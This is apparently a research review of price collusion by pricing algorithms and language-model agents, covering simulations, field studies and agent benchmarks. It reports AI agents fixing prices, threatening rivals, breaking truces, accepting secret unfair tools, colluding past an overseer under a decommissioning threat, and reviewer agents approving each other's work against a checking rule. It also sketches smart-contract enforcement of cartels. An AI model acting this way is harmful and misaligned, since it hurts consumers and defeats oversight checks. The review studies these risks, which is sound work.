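| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
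| 2 DeepSeek, 2 GPT | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

Claude and Gemini sellers earned 79% and 72% of the extra profit available to a monopoly. DeepSeek sellers earned 24%, and in half the runs their prices settled near the competitive level. GPT sellers earned none of it, mainly because their prices were too high. In 14 of 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, and many customers stopped buying.

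A shared default price can also hurt both sellers and consumers. In four of the 20 Gemini runs, all sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. These runs left consumers in all-Gemini markets worse off on average than they would have been under a monopoly.

#### Why mixing models did not lower collusion

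Across all runs, the average collusion index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in same-model markets, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The effect of mixing depended on the models. Gemini raised the index in all three of its pairings, though Lee does not interpret the GPT result because it reversed between two batches of runs. Claude lowered the index when paired with DeepSeek or GPT.

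Lee's explanation starts with the opening prices. Gemini opens highest, and its price falls for about 30 rounds before it mostly stops changing. Claude's price levels off at around the same time. The market price at that point tends to last, and it is usually still high if Gemini is in the market. Claude opens lower than Gemini, and DeepSeek, which undercuts more readily, pulls Claude's price down further before it levels off.

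The market with one seller on each model came closest to competition, and consumers kept 94% of what they gain from competitive rather than monopoly pricing. This may be due to the presence of GPT rather than to diversity. The three pairings without GPT have an average index of 0.66, compared with 0.58 for the three same-model markets without GPT. Lee did not test a market with Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek but no GPT, which would have separated the effect of diversity from that of GPT. The evidence for the individual mixing effects is also weak. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the seven is significant on Lee's main test, although the effect for one seller on each model is significant on a second test.

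#### Why two GPT sellers kept prices moving

Only 11 of 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of 120 without it. Two GPT sellers disrupted even Gemini, which settled in 19 of 20 runs on its own. GPT's plans had a rule to stay near rivals' prices and adjust when the gap grew too large, but no profit calculation. The other sellers responded to each small adjustment, and GPT then adjusted again.

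Mixing models other than GPT made little difference to stability. Of 60 runs with two of these models, 50 settled, compared with 52 of 60 runs with one. If agents on the same model were much better at predicting each other, the same-model markets should have settled more often than they did.

#### Why the seller that raised prices earned least

In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. The six-cent difference shifted enough customers to give each DeepSeek seller an advantage worth 28% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. The Gemini sellers could have ended this advantage by matching the lower price, but after round 30, when a rival newly undercut them, they cut their price in the next round only 22% of the time.

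Economists call it price leadership when one seller keeps the price high and others charge slightly less and win its customers. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. The gap between Claude and Gemini was small, and they earned equal profits in 14 of 20 runs. Lee says the order was the same in the market with one seller of each model, but Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek there.

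The ranking probably won't last, as Lee acknowledges. It comes from one prompt and from cheap models with minimal reasoning. GPT's failure isn't necessarily typical of OpenAI's models, since Fish and colleagues found that two GPT-4 agents earned well above the competitive profit.

### Differences in patience, data and software

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion about differences between sellers. They mostly used two agents running on a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1, and changed one thing about one of them. They told patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and myopic agents to use 0. They ran each combination ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, stopping a run early if the two prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

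| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive price | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient, same data | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One unable to see the rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| One larger model, one smaller | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Both myopic | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| One language model, one fixed Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% | never |
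| One language model, one adapting Q-learner | 1.58 | 8% | never |

In the two rows where prices never settled, the price shown is the lower of the two sellers' final prices, so it understates what customers paid on average.

The patience result fits the theory of repeated games, in which one myopic seller is enough to break collusion. Keppo and colleagues use similar reasoning to model missing data. If a rival detects a price cut only some of the time, the expected punishment is weaker, so the undercutter must be more patient for collusion to hold. In the two-seller market, collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.39 if the rival detects every cut, 0.56 if it detects half, and 0.87 if it detects one in ten.

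These thresholds are all below 0.95, so the theory alone does not explain why hiding prices from one seller had such a large effect. One run suggests a simpler reason, which is that the seller without data didn't react to its rival's prices. It chose 1.60. Its better-informed rival tried 1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55. The seller without data may have been able to infer the cut from its own falling sales, but it stayed at 1.60.

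The difference in model size hardly lowered prices, but prices took more than twice as long to settle. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as a leader that established a high price for the smaller one to follow. In their example run, however, the larger model ended up charging slightly less, 1.75 against about 1.80, so it avoided the penalty that Gemini incurred in Lee's markets.

Keppo and colleagues also report that adding sellers breaks up collusion, with prices 36% above the competitive level for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. But they compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47. The same demand formula gives competitive prices of 1.37, 1.33 and 1.31 for three, four and five sellers, so prices were actually 46%, 23% and 15% above the competitive level. Collusion did weaken beyond three sellers, but even five sellers kept prices above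 that level.

#### A newer model and an instruction not to collude

Keppo and colleagues repeated some tests with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, running each one five times. Two patient agents charged 2.31, a patient and a myopic agent charged 2.00, and two agents with unequal data charged 2.09. They take these results as support for the main results, because differences between the sellers again lowered prices.

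Differences between the sellers helped customers here, but they also raised profits by bringing the sellers much closer to the most profitable cartel price. The two patient agents had priced above the monopoly price of 1.92, and at their average price the demand formula gives a collusion index of only about 0.14. For the patient and myopic pair, it gives about 0.96.

Keppo and colleagues then added an instruction to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how. The two patient agents' average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, just above the unit cost of 1 and well below the competitive price. When the agents had unequal data, the average price fell from 2.09 to 1.44, close to the competitive level. The instruction works in this setting, but a firm would have little reason to use it, because at 1.04 each seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit. Keppo and colleagues also doubt that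 a regulator could check whether firms had included it.

### How both results can be right

Lee changed the model but gave all sellers the same goal and price history. Keppo and colleagues got their clearest reductions by changing one seller's goal or hiding its rival's prices, while both sellers ran on the same model. Lee's mixed markets therefore provide little evidence about rivals with different time horizons or data.

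The experiments mostly agree where they overlap. Sellers often still colluded when one of them used a different language model, whether a smaller model from the same family or one from another company. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs from the same provider. Collusion was disrupted much more when one seller's software kept changing its price in ways that prevented the other from settling on a stable response. This happened with Q-learning in one set of experiments and with GPT-5 nano in the other.

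A firm's choice of model may therefore matter less than the goal and data it gives the agent. Shops that use the same model may compete harder if one needs sales this week and the other is planning for next year, as Keppo and colleagues found with myopic and patient agents. Lee found that sellers on different models, Gemini and Claude, can collude if both aim for long-run profit and see every price. Neither paper varied the model together with the goal or data, but real rivals probably differ in several of these ways at once.

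## Rivals that use the same pricing vendor or platform

Rivals with different models, goals and data can end up with aligned prices if they buy their pricing from the same company. Each firm sends the vendor its sales, stock and costs, and the vendor's software calculates a price for each firm. The firms never contact one another. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, compare this to a hub-and-spoke cartel, in which a go-between (the hub) coordinates competitors (the spokes).

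Suppose two apartment buildings on the same street use the same software, and the first has six empty flats. An owner setting the rent alone would cut it and draw some tenants away from the second building. A program that sets both rents can count the second building's loss against the first building's gain, and so recommend a smaller cut. Whether it does so depends on its design and on what the intermediary knows and controls:

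- Pooled private data. The vendor uses one client's unpublished figures to set another client's price. The best-known dispute over this concerns RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to American landlords and agreed in a proposed 2025 settlement to stop using competitors' non-public data when generating prices.
- One algorithm without pooling. Each client's data stay separate, but the same rules set all their prices. The vendor can write those rules knowing that its algorithm will often compete against itself.
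- A platform's rules. A marketplace need not recommend any price. It decides which offers shoppers see first, and every seller adapts to that. Some platforms also police prices directly. The Phoenix Center's *A Price Conscious Marketplace and Market Efficiency* discusses a preliminary decision of February 2026 in which Germany's cartel office objected to Amazon's price controls on its marketplace sellers.

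### Why a vendor might leave the average price alone

Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, showed that a vendor concerned only with selling licences should not expect to earn higher fees by pushing up its clients' prices. A firm will pay no more for the software than the profit it adds. If a rival's software sets a high price, a firm without the software can profit by undercutting it, which reduces what that firm would pay for a licence.

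In Harrington's model, two firms sell similar products, and each sells *a* − *bp* + *dr* units, where *p* is its own price and *r* is its rival's. The strength of demand, *a*, varies around an average of μ. The vendor's software can track these changes, but a firm without it has to charge one price throughout. With a unit cost of *c*, the price that each firm's own software would charge, if each could build equally good software, and the price that the vendor's software charges are

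$$p_{\text{own}}=\frac{a+bc}{2b-d},\qquad p_{\text{vendor}}=\frac{\mu+bc}{2b-d}+\frac{a-\mu}{2(b-d)}$$

Harrington's numerical example has *b* = 1, *d* = 0.6, *c* = 10 and demand spread evenly between 80 and 120. The formulas then give these prices:

| Demand | Firms' own software | Vendor's software | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (80) | 64.3 | 53.6 | 105.0 |
| Average (100) | 78.6 | 78.6 | 130.0 |
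| Strong (120) | 92.9 | 103.6 | 155.0 |

On average, the vendor's price equals the competitive price, but it rises and falls with demand as steeply as a monopolist's would. Buyers are still worse off, because the price is above the competitive level when they most want the product and below it only when they want it less.

The vendor stops there because no firm would buy software that set the monopoly price. In this example, two firms using such software would earn 5,843 each on average, but a firm that turned it down and undercut its rival would earn 7,056. With the prices in the table, a user earns 4,785 and a firm that turns the software down earns 4,702, so the vendor can charge up to 83. A firm without the software can't adjust its price to changes in demand, so its expected profit depends only on its rival's average price. Larger price swings around the same average therefore make the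 software more valuable without raising the profit from refusing it.

The result depends on two restrictions that Harrington imposed to keep the vendor from acting as a cartel manager. The fee can't depend on clients' profits, and the algorithm can't take account of whether the rival has also bought it. If the algorithm could do so, and charged the monopoly price only when both firms were clients, a firm would still earn 4,702 without it but would now earn 5,843 with it, before the fee. The vendor could then charge up to 1,141, nearly 14 times as much as under the restriction. Real vendors know who their clients are, so they have a considerable incentive to design their algorithms this way.

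Demand must also vary enough for the vendor in Harrington's model to sell to both firms. When demand is nearly constant, the vendor sells to only one firm and commits it to a higher average price, and the other firm then raises its price too.

In practice, clients can often ignore a recommendation. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) allows for this and again finds no increase in the average price. Clients in their model are tempted to price below the recommendation when demand is strong and above it when demand is weak, and the vendor deters this by threatening to cut off service. Prices vary more as more firms adopt the software. Harrington disclosed that a defendant in litigation over such software had retained him, and the paper states that nobody connected with the litigation funded the work.

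In the laboratory experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, participants were more willing to adopt a pricing algorithm when it only recommended prices, which they could overrule, than when it set prices itself. Adoption fell in both cases as participants gained experience, and ranged from 45% to 86% depending on the treatment and the stage of the experiment. There was only limited evidence that the algorithm helped participants collude.

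### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes in real time to a public authority, which passes them on to consumer apps and websites. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these records to study how margins changed after pricing software became widely available in 2017.

The researchers couldn't see which stations had bought pricing software, so they inferred it from behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, explain that they tracked how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. If at least two of these measures shifted abruptly within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, mostly in the summer of 2017.

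Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, such as having a better manager. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's decision shouldn't depend on one station's manager. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

This effect varied with local competition. Assad and colleagues found no increase in margins at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40%, compared with markets where no station had adopted it. If the software had only been better at forecasting demand, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. The pattern has held across versions of the study, although the estimate for two-station markets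 rose from 28% in an early paper by Assad to 38% in a 2021 draft.

The 2021 draft, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted pricing programs. Stations in these markets became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This is what one would expect if the programs had gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

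The study can't show that a shared vendor caused any of this, because the researchers did not know which software each station used. Two neighbouring adopters might have used the same vendor or different ones, and they could have coordinated just by watching each other's public prices. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software to find out.

### Apartment rents in the United States

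Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, used industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles to work out which pricing software management companies used. They matched these choices to rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. Their data cover more than 37,000 buildings in the 50 largest metropolitan markets. The two dominant programs were RealPage's YieldStar and a rival called LRO, which RealPage bought in December 2017.

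The software made rents more responsive to the market. During the recession of 2008–2010, buildings that used it had lower rents and fewer vacancies than similar buildings nearby. During the recovery of 2014–2016, they had higher rents and more vacancies. Either coordination or faster adjustment to rising demand could explain the higher rents in the recovery, but coordination would not explain the lower rents in the recession.

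To look for coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats. Better forecasting alone should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. Higher costs in those neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern, however, so the researchers also estimated a model of how renters in ten cities choose between apartments and used it to compare two accounts of how landlords set rents. A simple way to write them is that each building maximizes

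$$\pi_i+\tau\sum_{j\neq i}\pi_j$$

where π is a building's profit and the sum covers the other buildings on the same software. If τ = 0, landlords compete, and if τ = 1, they maximize joint profit.

Each account implies a markup, and subtracting it from the rent gives an implied cost. If the account is right, unexplained changes in this cost should be unrelated to anything that affects markups but not costs, such as how closely a building resembles its competitors. Before the merger, both among YieldStar users and among LRO users, joint profit maximization fit the data better than competition did. The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. This difference is the best field evidence that sharing a vendor matters, since landlords in both groups used pricing software and operated in the same cities.

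The cost to renters is less certain. Calder-Wang and Kim's paper puts the extra markup at $25 per apartment per month in 2019, across about 4.2 million apartments. It gives a total of about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for that many apartments comes to $1.26 billion. Slides they presented six days after the paper's date put the markup at $53. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. It estimated the cost at $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*.

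Calder-Wang and Kim did not have access to the algorithms, and they say they can't explain how the coordination arises or judge whether it is legal. Their test also only shows which of the two accounts fits better. Harrington's vendor fits neither, because it doesn't change the average price but sets higher prices than competing firms would when demand is strong. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary paper by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), considers the further possibility that pooling information changes rents even when landlords don't collude.

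### Online sellers and fast repricing

Pricing software can raise online prices even if only one seller has the fastest version. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that online retailers differed in how often they could change prices, and that the faster ones responded quickly when slower rivals changed theirs. In their model, this can raise everyone's price because a slow seller has less reason to cut its price if it knows a fast rival will respond before the cut wins many customers.

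Under Harrington's demand formula, with demand fixed at 100, two sellers that set prices simultaneously would both charge 78.6. If the slower seller had to commit to a price first and the faster one could then choose its best response, they would charge about 86 and 81, respectively. The faster seller would earn more, and neither would need to punish the other to sustain these prices. Brown and MacKay observed the speed differences and quick responses, but the claim that these raise prices for all sellers relies on their model.

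Many sellers on Amazon's marketplace use repricers, programs that typically apply a fixed rule to rivals' prices and don't learn. Lee cites Musolff (2022), which found repricing patterns there consistent with tacit collusion. Vendors supply templates for these rules, but Harrington and Ortner point out that each seller decides whether its rule is aggressive or accommodating. Musolff's findings are therefore better evidence of the strategies sellers choose than of a vendor aligning them, and such patterns alone can't establish an agreement.

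All of this software predates pricing agents built on language models. The petrol data end in 2018 and the rent data in 2019. Lee's 2026 review lists no field study of sellers that let a language model set their prices, so the evidence on such sellers comes from simulations. These sellers might reach high prices in less than the year that German petrol stations took, since language models in simulations do so within a few dozen rounds.

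### Platforms, sellers and AI shopping agents

Language models also act for buyers, which gives a platform and its sellers a common target. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a marketplace with six sellers and an AI shopping agent. The platform chose how heavily to weight quality against sellers' bids for prominence in its ranking, and whether to add endorsement badges or decoy products. Sellers chose how much to bid and how heavily to load their product descriptions with keywords and other persuasive tricks. The platform and sellers learned by Q-learning over 20,000 rounds in each of 100 runs.

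The shopping agent was a formula, not a live language model. It weighed quality and price but, based on published tests of real models, gave large bonuses to products near the top of the list. In one of those tests, Claude Sonnet 4 picked products from the top half of the listings 77% of the time.

Affonso measured consumer surplus as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, and compared it with a fair market in which the platform ranked by quality and sellers used no tricks:

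| Who learned | Consumer surplus | Change from fair market |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (fair market) | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Each seller's price was fixed, so the harm came entirely from shoppers choosing worse products. In the fair market, shoppers did about as well on average as if they had always bought the second-best product, compared with the third-best when both sides learned.

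The two separate effects add up to a loss of 17.4%, but the actual loss was 19.7 percentage points larger. When the platform ranked by quality, the better sellers, which had higher profits per sale, invested most in their descriptions, and this steered the agent towards good products. Once the platform sold the top positions, sellers of poor products could buy the places where the tricks worked best. Without the agent's biases, the extra loss fell to 0.7 points.

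The size of the harm depends heavily on how Affonso set up the shopping agent. A top position was worth up to 1.30 in the agent's formula, while the differences in quality and price between products were worth only about 0.15. The agent also had to buy something, so the platform could never lose a sale by ranking products badly.

Probably none of this is collusion. Affonso calls it "vertical tacit collusion" but also says that it requires no coordination, because the platform and the sellers each profit from exploiting the agent whatever the other does. Nobody has to resist a temptation to undercut, so punishment would have nothing to deter, and Harrington's definition of collusion doesn't apply. The broader definition, based on who gains and who loses, doesn't fit well either, since Affonso reports that sellers' profits fell. "Parallel exploitation" would be a more accurate name. Shoppers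 are still harmed, but blocking communication between the platform and its sellers would not help them, because there was none in the simulation.

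## Agreements between agents that can send messages

An agent that can message its rivals can propose a common price before anyone charges it, whereas agents that see only each other's prices have to find one by trial and error.

Messages help even more with dividing up customers. Sellers with similar costs have no obvious way to split a market, but if they can write to each other, they can agree on who gets what share. Messages also make threats clearer. A seller that sees a rival's price fall can't easily tell whether the rival is punishing it or trying to win customers, but a rival that can send messages can explain why it cut its price and what would make it stop.

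Economists call such promises cheap talk because they don't themselves change anyone's profit. In a simulated contest between vending machines, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50. According to Reece's (2026) summary of a TechCrunch article, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. If three machines share the customers equally at $2.15, and every customer then switches to the cheapest bottle, the cut costs Sol a penny per bottle but triples its sales while its stock lasts.

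### What makes an agreement hold

The payoffs in Cao and Hu's example form a prisoner's dilemma. Two sellers earn 3.0 each if both charge the high price and 2.0 each if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5.

The usual remedy is repeated dealing. If a price cut leads to low prices in every later round, keeping the agreement is worthwhile in this example at any discount factor of at least 1/3. The threat of low prices fails if both sellers know which round is the last. Neither has anything to lose by cutting its price in that round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

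Side payments help when an agreement favours one seller, for example by having the one with lower costs serve every customer. That seller can pay the other to stay out. But whichever side acts second can cheat, either by taking the payment and competing anyway or by keeping the customers and not paying. Agents can limit this risk by paying in small instalments, which a protocol like x402 makes cheap. They can also take turns winning, which compensates each seller with sales instead of money.

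#### Programs that read each other

Sellers that can make binding commitments don't need future rounds to keep prices high. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program instead of a choice, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. Two sellers could both submit a program that charges the high price if the other program's text is identical to its own, and the low price otherwise.

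The two programs match, so both sellers charge the high price and earn 3.0. A seller that submits anything else faces a rival charging the low price and earns 2.0 at best, so neither gains by switching programs, even though the game lasts only one round. Tennenholtz showed that programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, which is 2.0 here.

Comparing texts is fragile, because one extra space in either program would break the agreement. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) proposes a program that works even when the other program's text is different. With a small probability ε, it charges the high price outright. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and charges the price that program chooses. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that charges the high price, and every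 level above copies it. A seller that always charges the low price earns 2.0 + 1.5ε against this program, which is less than the 3.0 it would earn if both charged the high price, as long as ε is below two-thirds.

Today's AI agents can't make commitments of this kind directly. An agent's behavior depends on its model, instructions and memory, and A2A is meant for agents that don't share any of these. Even if an operator published its agent's instructions, a rival would have no proof that the agent was following them.

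The nearest practical substitute is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain such as Ethereum whose code is public, runs as written and can hold money. Two sellers could each place a deposit in the contract and lose it if they charge less than the agreed price. In the example, any deposit above 0.5 makes the high price the better choice whatever the rival does. The contract needs a record of the prices charged, which is easy to get if sales settle on the same blockchain. Otherwise, someone has to report the prices honestly. ERC-8004 and x402 include no such contract, but agents that use them already have blockchain accounts and could use these to set one up.

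None of the experiments below gave agents a way to make binding agreements, so any agreement depended on repeated dealings between the agents or on their willingness to keep their word.

### Price floors by the third round

Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. All sellers had the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they could message each other privately, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. In round 1, one agent noted that they all paid 10 wholesale, warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches.

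Anthropic also counts it as collusion that the agents still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board after every direct channel was gone. That is harder to accept because Anthropic does not give the price they matched. Sellers with identical products and costs would also end up at the same price, just above 10, if they competed as hard as possible. The price floors are much better evidence of collusion, because competing agents would have had no use for them.

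### Messages in auctions

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, measured how much messages between sellers affect collusion by running the same market with and without them. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded lots of metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. In each round, the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and each pair traded at the midpoint. When messages were allowed, each seller could send one per round to all the other sellers. The sellers' instructions did not suggest using messages to collude.

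The table gives averages for sellers running on GPT-4.1. The comparison between messages and no messages uses ten sessions. The last column is a rough calculation that divides total profit by the average margin over $80. The sellers could have traded at most 150 lots.

| Condition | Average trade price | Total seller profit | Approximate lots traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
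| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers that could send messages asked for higher prices, and their asking prices became more alike as the session went on. Without messages, asking prices were no longer above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. Yet the sellers with messaging earned less in total, because buyers often refused to pay. By the same rough calculation, buyers' total gain fell from about $980 without messages to $410 with them, so the messages seem to have hurt both sides. The profit estimates are imprecise, though, and the sellers' loss could be due to chance. Agrawal and colleagues also found that sellers earned more from their high asking prices towards the end, so a longer auction might have favoured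 the cartel.

The CEO put pressure on the sellers by telling them in a message that management was tracking the average price of their trades, and that an agent without healthy margins would be decommissioned. Tracking the average price rewards a few expensive sales over many ordinary ones, and the sellers traded that way. Another model acted as overseer and scored the sellers' messages for collusion. The sellers knew about the overseer, and a top score permanently limited their messages to five characters. Oversight lowered prices when it was the only pressure on the sellers, but made almost no difference once the CEO had sent the message.

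Sellers also colluded when they ran on different models. A group of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers earned slightly more than groups using either model alone, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

#### Thirteen models and a chat channel

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, posted on the forum LessWrong, compared more models in a smaller auction. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds. They could see past trades but not live bids, and could use a chat channel if they chose. Their instructions gave them only one goal, to maximize cumulative profit.

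OpenAI's o3 read the logs and gave each agent's conduct an "illegality score" out of 10. Grok 4 scored at least 7 in 75% of games, DeepSeek R1 in 71%, o4-mini in 62%, Qwen-3 235B in 57% and o3 itself in 51%. The share was 47% for Mistral Medium 3, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% for Claude Opus 4, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 30% for Grok 3 Mini. It was lowest for DeepSeek V3 (26%), GPT-4o (23%) and Grok 3 (19%).

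These figures measure what agents proposed more than what their cartels achieved. Several of the highest scores went to agents for repeatedly asking others to fix prices, whether or not the others complied. Some agents went beyond asking. A Grok 4 seller worked out a rotation for winning the high bid and told another seller to sit out when it could not trade profitably. An o3 seller shared what it knew about a buyer's bids, information that no seller could have learned from public prices.

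When sellers could not message each other, some made deals with buyers instead. A Claude Opus 4 seller arranged to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at the midpoint, 52. The extreme offers put both ahead of their rivals in the queue, and neither got a worse price because trades settled halfway between the bid and the ask. The post itself describes this pricing rule as unrealistic, so the deals are better evidence that models find loopholes than that they would form the same alliances in a real exchange.

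### Cartels among vending machines

Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, has a language model run a simulated vending-machine business. In its Arena version, which Futurism describes, several agents run machines at the same location. The agents can email and trade with each other, and their customers almost always pick the cheapest option. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in this version.

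Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows one agent's reasoning and messages in such a cartel. Claude Opus 4.8 worried that another agent might report it for collusion, but decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, agreed to a deal and raised its core drink prices by about 34%. When a competitor cut its prices, Opus 4.8 warned it in an email that Opus 4.8 and a partner had larger reserves and would outlast it in a price war. In the same email, Opus 4.8 promised to hold its own prices if the competitor restored the agreed ones, so the message included both the reward and the punishment that Harrington's definition requires.

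*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that the next model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. These runs came from business simulations that Andon Labs uses internally, not from the Arena. With so few runs, two models equally inclined to collude would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. Fable 5 also colluded more in the Arena, but that result comes from only five runs.

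| Model | Internal simulations with a cartel | Conduct in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 of 12 | The only model to propose fixing prices |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 12 | Accepted proposals |
| GPT-5.5 | – | Never accepted |

Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude. Andon Labs reports that this explains only part of the difference, since the share of Fable 5's emails that involved coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

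Later Arena runs pitted Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT two and Kimi one, though these counts depend partly on how many truces each model joined. Such cheating may have been customers' main protection from cartels in this market. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. There is no evidence that breaking truces helped it win, but doing so clearly didn't ruin it.

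### What agents accept and refuse

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models two optional tools for colluding in competitive games. One was a private channel to a single partner, and the other gave the pair secret strategic hints. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Agents could refuse without penalty, and a tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

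Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The models answered differently when the description changed. Each cell below gives the acceptance rate for the private channel, followed by the rate for the hints.

| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral description | Ethical concerns raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100%, 98% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 16% |
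| DeepSeek-R1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 3%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0%, 0% | 58%, 90% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 49% | 0%, 0% |

The neutral description still made clear that access was private and exclusive, but left out the word "unfair" and any mention of working against others. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the tools under neutral wording. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted harmless analysis and guidance tools at most 37% of the time under the same wording, so they were not accepting every tool they were offered. One could still argue that a private channel is an ordinary business tool and that accepting one isn't collusion.

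Collusion also requires a partner that agrees to it. When GPT-4.1 accepted the secret hints, it invited Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be its partner 97% of the time, and Claude refused every invitation. Only 3% of the offers of hints made to GPT-4.1 led to a working alliance.

Zeng and Rudzicz used four small open models to study what happened after acceptance. In one game, players lie about the cards they put down, and only the next player may challenge a claim. Allied players with a private channel promised not to challenge each other in about 74% of their messages. Their overall challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score tripled. No rule forced them to keep these promises, but the games continued with the same players, so a betrayed partner could have stopped cooperating.

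### Agreements that outlast their reward

The Q-learning sellers in earlier experiments lost most of their high prices when they met a new partner. *Sticky Collusion* tested whether collusion between language models is equally fragile, using a code-checking task instead of a market. Two agents reviewed each other's work under a rule that they could approve it only after reading the complete log. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long and the channel carried only 200 characters, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything, but the reward favoured approval. Once a pair had twice approved each other's work in the same episode, the experiment saved the pair's history and replayed it with one thing changed.

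| Share of decisions that broke the rule | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve, after a notice that the reward has ended | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Remaining agent approves, after the reward ends and a new partner arrives | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| New partner approves, in the same runs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both approve, after the reward ends and both lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

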